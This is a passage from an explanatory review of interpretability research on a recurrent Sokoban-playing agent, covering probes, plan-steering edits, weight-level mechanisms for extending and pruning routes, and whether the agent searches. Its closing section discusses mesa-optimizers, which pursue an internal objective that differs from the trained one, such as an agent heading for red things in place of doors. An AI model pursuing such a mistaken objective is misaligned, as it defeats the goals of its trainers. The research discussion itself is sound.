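The trained vectors work far better on average, but the random ones vary widely. Their five success rates average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set of random vectors steered the agent successfully more than two-thirds of the time. This is probably because the levels offer just two routes, so a vector that only disrupts the network's representation of the short route may be enough to send the agent down the other. The cleanest comparison is for box routes at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

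When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, steering became much less successful for agent routes and somewhat less so for box routes. The high scores for agent routes therefore come largely from closing the short route, after which the network finds the rest of the long one. In their examples, the plan decoded four steps later ran along the long route, including squares that nobody had edited. An agent that had only remembered a cue such as "go left" would have no plan to extend to those squares.

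Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the network works out what an edit implies. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor that the obvious first push would seal. The agent solved most of them with thinking time and none without it. The researchers then added a single arrow at the corridor entrance, representing the agent stepping in. With this arrow and still no thinking time, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed. The arrow didn't specify where to push the box, so to make use of it, the network had to drop its plan to push the box onto that square and push it somewhere else.

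This arrow worked very well at layer 2, where an arrow for pushing the box aside did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, however, the box arrow was much more effective than the arrow for the agent. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that layer 3 still updates the box routes.

Together, these results satisfy Bush and colleagues' own definition of planning. The network represents routes, acts on them, and changes those that would fail. The evidence that it evaluates routes is more limited, consisting of the hand-picked revisions and the corridor levels.

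They also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies gained more from five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels if their plans were easier to decode or improved more during those thinking steps. We would expect this if the plans produced the gains, but many things improve early in training, and any two of them will correlate across copies of a single network. Comparing several networks at the same stage of training would be a better test.

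### A harder test on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that the levels with two routes were toy examples, and repeated the experiment on Boxoban's hard levels. Their probes received both parts of the hidden state from all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. The team excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score, pooled over the labels, was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box-direction probe correctly predicted about 90% of actual box moves 50 steps before they happened.

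They used a more precise edit. Where the earlier method adds the same vector whatever the network already represents, theirs raises the logit p · h of the desired label to a chosen level α by the smallest possible change:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

For example, if p = (2, 0) and h = (2, 1), the logit is 4. To raise it to α = 10, the edit adds (10 − 4) / 4 = 1.5 times p to h, giving h′ = (5, 1). The researchers also set the logits of the other labels to zero, then checked whether the agent or the box moved in the new direction.

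| Probe | Average success | At least one of three directions works |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues added the last column because the network seemed to resist edits that would trap a box. For each move, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. But three tries would succeed more often than one even without such resistance. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20% for the agent probe. The observed rates are close to these, so they do not show that the network specifically resists edits that would trap a box.

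The two sets of results look contradictory because edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to box routes in the toy levels but barely worked in the hard levels.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of edits the researchers made. Bush and colleagues edited the plan towards a second route that also solved the level, changing many squares and continuing the edits as the agent moved. Taufeeque and colleagues picked an arbitrary new direction, often a bad one, and edited only the square where the agent or box was, so the rest of the cell state still held the old plan. They suspect that this contradiction explains many of the failures. They also report that when they stopped editing towards a worse plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

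The levels also differ in how much freedom the agent has. In a toy level, the agent can walk either way without affecting any box. In a hard level, most of its steps serve to get it behind the next box, so an arrow that moves it off its path conflicts with the plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the box plan takes priority over the agent's route. Edits to the route did work in their simple level with one box and two equally good paths. Bush and colleagues had reached a similar view from the decoded plans, which contained far fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent's steps.

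A smaller difference is in the agent probes. Taufeeque and colleagues decoded the direction the agent would leave a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to decode from a single square than the direction it would enter. The networks were also trained for very different lengths of time.

An average of 49.3% on hard levels is still strong evidence that the box plan controls behaviour, because the edit has to produce moves that the agent had no reason to make. It is also a more realistic estimate of how reliably somebody could steer the agent than the figures from levels with a ready-made alternative.

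### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a network with nine layers that runs only one tick per time step, as most recurrent agents do. After 100 million training steps, it solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve 5.3% more of the medium ones. Its plans for moving boxes were decodable only in layers 6 to 8, and its plans for the agent's own movement only in layers 8 and 9. A network with one layer and nine ticks also had decodable plans, although thinking time helped it solve just 0.8% more levels.

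Taufeeque and colleagues tested the smallest version, DRC(1,1), and found an F1 score of 72.3% for its box plans. The probe did well on moves in the near future and worse on distant ones, and the plans improved with thinking time. This fits the network's play, which is weakest on levels that require long plans.

Both groups also examined a feedforward ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues decoded its box plans from all layers together with an F1 of 84.5%, and predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The network starts from scratch on every board, so its plans did not improve over time steps, but they did improve over the first few layers within a single pass. The researchers concluded that, of the findings about the DRC, only the representation of a plan carries over to the ResNet.

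Bush and colleagues emphasised the improvement within a forward pass. In their ResNet, which had 24 blocks of layers, box plans were easiest to decode around block 10 and the agent's route around block 16. They suggest that the network first computes where the boxes go and then how the agent should walk. Edits worked very well at the first block, even though the probes there were less accurate.

The two accounts are compatible. A feedforward network can develop a plan from layer to layer, and a recurrent one can also do so from step to step. Memory is therefore not necessary for a plan, but it lets the DRC keep improving one. The ResNet also complicates Chung and colleagues' comparison. Their "non-planning" agent, like the ResNet, was a convolutional network without recurrence, so it may have represented plans too.

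The evidence from outside Sokoban is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the approach directions they had decoded in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, though the scores were fairly low. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often towards a pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of these paths changed during play. They call these results very preliminary, and they did not edit the plans. They settled on 16 steps only after their first choice had failed, so the result needs confirming on a new agent.

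### AI researchers repeat the study

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used the Sokoban work as a test for automated research. Stephen Chung also co-wrote the original study. Du and Chung gave six AI agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether such networks form internal plans. The agents worked in Station, an environment where they could choose their own projects, run experiments and read each other's papers, but had no access to the web.

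Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings: four about decoding, four about how plans form and three about interventions. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 findings, or 75.8%. Other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The agents did best on the decoding results. They missed the finding that the network plans forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time.

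This gives some support to the main findings, since the agents had to choose their own probes and experiments. It is not a fully independent replication, because the original paper came out in 2025 and may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents. Recall alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the other systems used some of the same models and did much worse. A language model also graded the reports, although Du and Chung report high agreement with an expert who did not know which system had written each one.

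The missing result is harder to interpret. Du and Chung attribute it to the agents' difficulty in building deeper explanations on their early discoveries, and their study gives no evidence against bidirectional planning. But the evidence for bidirectional planning relies more on selected examples than the evidence for the other findings does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* tests it more directly by looking in the network's weights for connections that would extend a route in each direction.

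## The Sokoban agent's weights: how a plan is built, pruned and chosen

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified connections in the weights of a DRC(3,3) that extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It also found connections that remove dead ends and choose between competing routes. The final version was published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The work explains only part of the network, but it helps explain several results from the probes.

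### Path channels

The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a map of the board with one number, called an activation, for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and grouped them by what the activations seemed to represent.

| Group | Channels | What the activations represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave each square |
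| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave each square |
| Combined path | 29 | moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, agent's square | 4 | the agent's next move |
| Next action, whole board | 4 | the same move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If a "push right" channel is active on a square, the agent will at some point push a box right from there. The other 37 channels mostly hold short-lived information.

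The probes of Bush and colleagues showed only the next time a box would leave a square. The path channels can also store a later crossing, because some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box will soon cross a square going right, and a second box will cross it later going down. The short-term "push right" channel is active at that square, and a long-term "push down" channel holds the later move. Through one of the LSTM's gates, the "push right" activation keeps the short-term "push down" channel off until the first box has passed. The later move then passes into that channel.

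Labels assigned by eye can be wrong, so the researchers tested them with a regression that predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% when the regression used the current board alone. For entity channels, adding the later moves helped little (77% against 71%), as expected for channels that mark visible objects. For unlabelled channels, the correlation rose from 16% to 40%, so they may also hold information about the future that nobody has yet described.

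### Does the plan depend on these channels?

To find out where the network stores its memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the long-term contents of selected channels. At every step, they replaced those channels' stored activations with ones the network computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still contribute to short computations but could not build on earlier ones.

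| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in the solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

Erasing more channels should do more damage whatever they contain, so the last row compares equal numbers of channels. The loss was still about four times as large when path channels were erased.

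The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. Both figures count an attempt as successful if any of the alternative directions works. The channels may not give better control than the probe, because the gap is small and the probe's figure comes from hard levels, while the later study generally used medium ones. The edits do show that the control comes from identifiable parts of the network.

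Edits to the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. These channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the experiment also included steps when it was pushing one.

The weights show how the agent turns a plan for a box into a move. Kernels copy the box's route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The agent-movement channels also build the walk from one box to the next. Four other channels pick out the move on the agent's own square, and another four spread it across the board for the output layer to read. Editing either group of four changed the agent's move about 99% of the time.

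### Starting and extending a route

A convolutional kernel is a small grid of weights that links each square to its neighbours. The board below is small enough for readers to trace the main kernels by hand. It has walls on all sides, and the agent starts on a1.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | wall | wall |
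| 4 | floor | floor | floor | target |

The solution is to push the box down to b4 and then right to d4. Pushing it right first leads to a dead end at d2.

Routes begin in the encoder, which processes the image of the board. Its kernels respond to boxes and targets up to a few squares away. The box activates "push right" and "push down" on b2 and just beyond. The target activates "push right" on c4, because a move from there would push a box onto the target.

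Other kernels then lengthen these segments. Let R(x, y) be the "push right" activation in column x and row y, and D(x, y) the "push down" activation, with rows counted from the top. If we leave out the LSTM's gates and the links to other directions, each update changes R by roughly

ΔR(x, y) = a R(x − 1, y) + b R(x + 1, y) + c D(x, y − 1) − s(x, y)

The term with a extends a route forwards, since a box that moves right from one square lands on the next and by default keeps going. The term with b extends a route backwards, since a box can join a rightward route by arriving from the square on its left. The term with c adds a turn, so that a box arriving from above can continue to the right. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight. The stop signal, s, cancels activation that would otherwise spread into walls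 or past targets.

On the example board, "push right" spreads forwards from b2 to c2 and d2, and backwards from c4 to b4. "Push down" spreads from b2 to b3 and b4. At b4, a turn joins the downward route to the segment that grew from the target.

The network has kernels for planning in both directions, a and b, which is much better evidence for bidirectional planning than the few examples that Bush and colleagues decoded. The encoder also has kernels that respond to the new positions after the agent pushes a box, cancelling the part of the route that the agent has just completed.

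### Pruning a dead end

The rightward route on the example board next reaches the outer wall beside d2, where the stop signal is strong enough to make the activation negative. The backward term carries this negative value to d2, then c2, then b2. This erases the bad route with the same kernel that extends a good route back from a target. If b = 0.5 and the activation on the wall is −1, d2 loses 0.5 at the next update.

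The downward route also has a wall beyond its last square, but it survives pruning because the segment from the target keeps adding positive activation to it through the turn at b4.

Taufeeque and colleagues watched this happen on a 20 × 20 level. A route grew backwards from the target to a junction, went straight on until it hit a wall, then turned right and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back to the junction, and the route took the other direction and met one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the dead end remained in the plan, and the network planned a route that went through the wall.

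They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation. Changing the sign prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers had reason to expect a lower figure for short-term channels, because negative activations there also come from competition between directions. But changing the sign replaces a negative input with a positive one, which might sustain the neighbouring square regardless of what had been weakening it, so setting the activation to zero would be a cleaner test.

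### Choosing between routes

On b2, "push right" and "push down" are both active at first. At each square, the short-term channels for a direction tend to strengthen themselves and weaken those for the other directions, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. A simplified version for two directions with activations u and v is

u ← u + 0.5 (u − v), v ← v + 0.5 (v − u)

with both kept between 0 and 1. If pruning has left "push down" at 0.6 and "push right" at 0.4, they become 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.9 and 0.1, then 1 and 0. A small advantage becomes a firm choice within three updates. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can keep a plan for a later push in another direction.

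To test the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared during the first time step. By the end of the second, the network had settled on "push down", because that direction's connection to itself is slightly stronger. They then set the kernels through which the two directions inhibit each other to zero, and both routes stayed active, so the network needs this inhibition to break the tie.

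The result also shows a limitation of the earlier probes. They assigned each square a single direction and were trained on what the agent eventually did, so they would tend to show the route the agent chose and miss the competing one.

### How general and complete the account is

The researchers checked four other DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random weights. They found the path channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their own labels on the original network (an F1 score of 73.7%). Each of the four networks had 28 to 36 channels for box or agent movement, including some long-term ones. Their average kernels extended routes forwards and backwards, and most of the networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The mechanism therefore recurs across training runs, although all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

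These patterns are clearest in averages over many kernels. For "push down", most individual kernels do not match the ideal pattern. The network also uses several channels for each direction, partly because a kernel moves information only one square at a time, so copies in different layers let a route grow faster.

Taufeeque and colleagues also traced the inhibition through training. With p as the average weight from a direction to itself and q as the average weight between different directions, they computed

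(p − q) / (|p| + |q|)

This measure went from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The paper describes the change as a rapid transition, but the measure exaggerates how sudden the change was, because it equals +1 whenever p is positive and q is negative, whether the weights are 0.01 and −0.01 or 0.5 and −0.2. The weights kept growing long afterwards.

Parts of the agent's play remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box, switches to another and returns to the first. This can save steps, but the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the plan for no obvious reason. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when these are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

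### Larger boards

The network applies the same kernels to every square, so in principle it can plan on a board of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on human-designed levels, after replacing its output layers with a simpler readout.

| Size of the level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
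| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Larger levels often have more boxes and harder puzzles, so size is not the only reason for the decline. The new readout was also imperfect, matching the original layer's action only 77.9% of the time on medium levels. Still, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training boards.

The later analysis found that the network struggles with very long routes because activation fades as it passes from square to square, and training never required routes to extend very far. The fading probably also explains why extra thinking time did not help on the long zigzag levels, since more updates don't strengthen a signal that has already died out.

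Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The largest zigzag level that the network could solve grew from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. The modified network also solved the level with the dead end at 40 × 40, whereas the original had failed at 30 × 30. In the main text of the published version, the factor for the 40 × 40 level is 1.4, but in the appendix it is 1.2, and results there show that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

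The factor can be too small or too large. Suppose each square passes on 0.8 of its activation, so that only 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01 is left after 20 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the fraction to 0.96, which leaves 0.44 after 20 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activation grows with distance until something limits it. Weak and mistaken routes then grow too, and the network can no longer prune them.

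### Does the network value each plan?

To compare plans by expected reward, the network would need a separate forecast for each, but the 2024 value probes had found none. Taufeeque and colleagues had also trained such probes on individual squares. These explained 41% to 79% of the variance in the critic's output, depending on the layer, but showed no visible pattern matching the values of different plans.

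The later study describes the path activations as analogous to a value function. Evidence for or against a route spreads along it, and the network uses the resulting activations to choose a direction. In this view, the 2024 probes had the wrong target, because the activations that determine the route are not a copy of the critic's value estimate.

The path activations do not measure expected reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not capture a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, after which it suppresses the alternatives.

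One test of this placed two unfinished routes in the network's hidden state at the start of a level. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and both were two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher activation because its last stretch was straight. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

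A forecast of reward would have favoured the shorter route in both cases. With the discount factor of 0.97, and counting only the pushes and the reward of 10 for finishing, the two routes are worth

7 pushes: 10 × 0.97⁶ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97⁶) ≈ 7.7

13 pushes: 10 × 0.97¹² − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97¹²) ≈ 5.8

In normal play, both routes would start growing at the same time, so the network would rarely make this mistake. The network prefers short routes because they form faster, and a researcher can separate a route's length from how fast it forms.

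### Is it search?

The 2024 definition of search has three parts, and the later evidence bears on each.

| Part of the definition | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Generate several plans, whole or partial | two routes for one box can be active at once | the network builds routes for separate boxes and never lays out alternative solutions to the whole level |
| Evaluate their predicted outcomes | routes that run into walls become negative and fade | activation also depends on straightness and timing |
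| Select the plan with the highest value | the stronger direction suppresses the others | the winner need not have the highest expected reward |

The first part no longer seems doubtful. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searched, partly because they had found no evidence that it represented several plans at once. The level with two equal routes provides that evidence, at least for a single box.

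The other two parts depend on what counts as a value. If a plan's value has to be a forecast of its reward, the network does not search. But this requirement seems too strict, because it would also exclude standard search algorithms such as breadth-first search. Breadth-first search extends every route one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without scoring any of them, much as the Sokoban network usually does.

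A more reasonable requirement is that the network's choice depends on where each route leads. The pruning experiment supports this, because the network kept a bad route when the researchers hid the wall from the mechanism that removes such routes. By this standard, the network does search for routes for individual boxes, using a crude score that mixes whether a route works with how easily it formed. There is much less evidence that it compares orders for moving the boxes, and choosing the order is often the hardest part of a Sokoban level.

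The researchers' wording has become more cautious. The 2025 title includes the term "value function", while the published abstract refers to a "planning-like algorithm". In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides about the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the phrase "sort of a value function".

### A transition model in the weights

The extension kernels encode the Sokoban rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right unless something is in the way. The network applies this rule anew to each board, so it can respond to a new wall, unlike the cached values and the successor representation in the five-square corridor. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the stop signal and the backward kernels could have pruned that route and allowed another to form.

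The same mechanisms may explain why the network sometimes ignored a shortcut that opened when a wall was removed. The old route still reached the target, so nothing made its activations negative, and it could keep suppressing the new route.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels represent part of a transition model. A complete model would predict the whole board after a push, including whether the box now blocks another box or cuts off the agent. This network has no single representation of the board that it updates to simulate moves. Its kernels also encode preferences along with the game's rules, such as a greater weight on going straight.

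A mathematical result might seem to make the discovery unsurprising. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. The goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

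|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be for an action to have a certain result at most 30 times in 100 tries, and the other for it to have that result more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so varying the number until its choice switches reveals the probability. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need to know these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover them from such agents' choices.

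The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban agent. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. It also assumes an agent that accepts many different goals, while this one always has the same goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and partially observed environments, but it still concerns what someone could compute from the agent's choices.

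Even where the theorem applies, it shows, as Richens and colleagues state, that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem without ever looking ahead. The Sokoban kernels are evidence about mechanism, because the network uses them to build its routes before it acts.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

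*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. It calls an optimizer produced by training a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's internal objective may differ from the one training rewarded. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might instead learn to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then skilfully head for the wrong object.

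This definition depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. So neither a high solve rate nor a benefit from extra thinking time can show that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues still called it one in a 2024 post, before anyone had examined these mechanisms. A commenter objected that the network might use the extra time only to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper feedforward network would. In their own paper that year, the team also doubted that the agent searched, and an agent that does not search is not a mesa-optimizer under this definition.

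The weight analysis answers much of this objection by showing that the network uses its time to extend, prune and choose routes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. They also argue that its objective differs harmlessly from the training reward, because the path activations leave out the penalty for each step.

However, the agent's choice of the 13-square route is weak evidence that it has a different objective. An agent that aimed to finish quickly but compared routes using a rough heuristic could make the same mistake. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, but this agent could be pursuing the right one imperfectly.

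It is also debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly. The entity channels mark the targets, and the kernels grow routes between the targets and the boxes. Together they amount to the goal of connecting boxes to targets, but much of that goal is built into how the kernels work. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes an earlier project that led to the Sokoban research, raises a similar issue. That project's network could connect any two points in a maze, which made it "technically a learned optimizer", but it could pursue so few kinds of goal that it revealed little about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent handles a harder problem, but its range of goals is nearly as narrow.

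Editing the entity channels would help settle the question. A researcher could mark an ordinary floor square as a target inside the network without changing the image of the board. If the network then planned to deliver a box there, and went around obstacles to do it, the marked square would be acting as an objective that guides its search.
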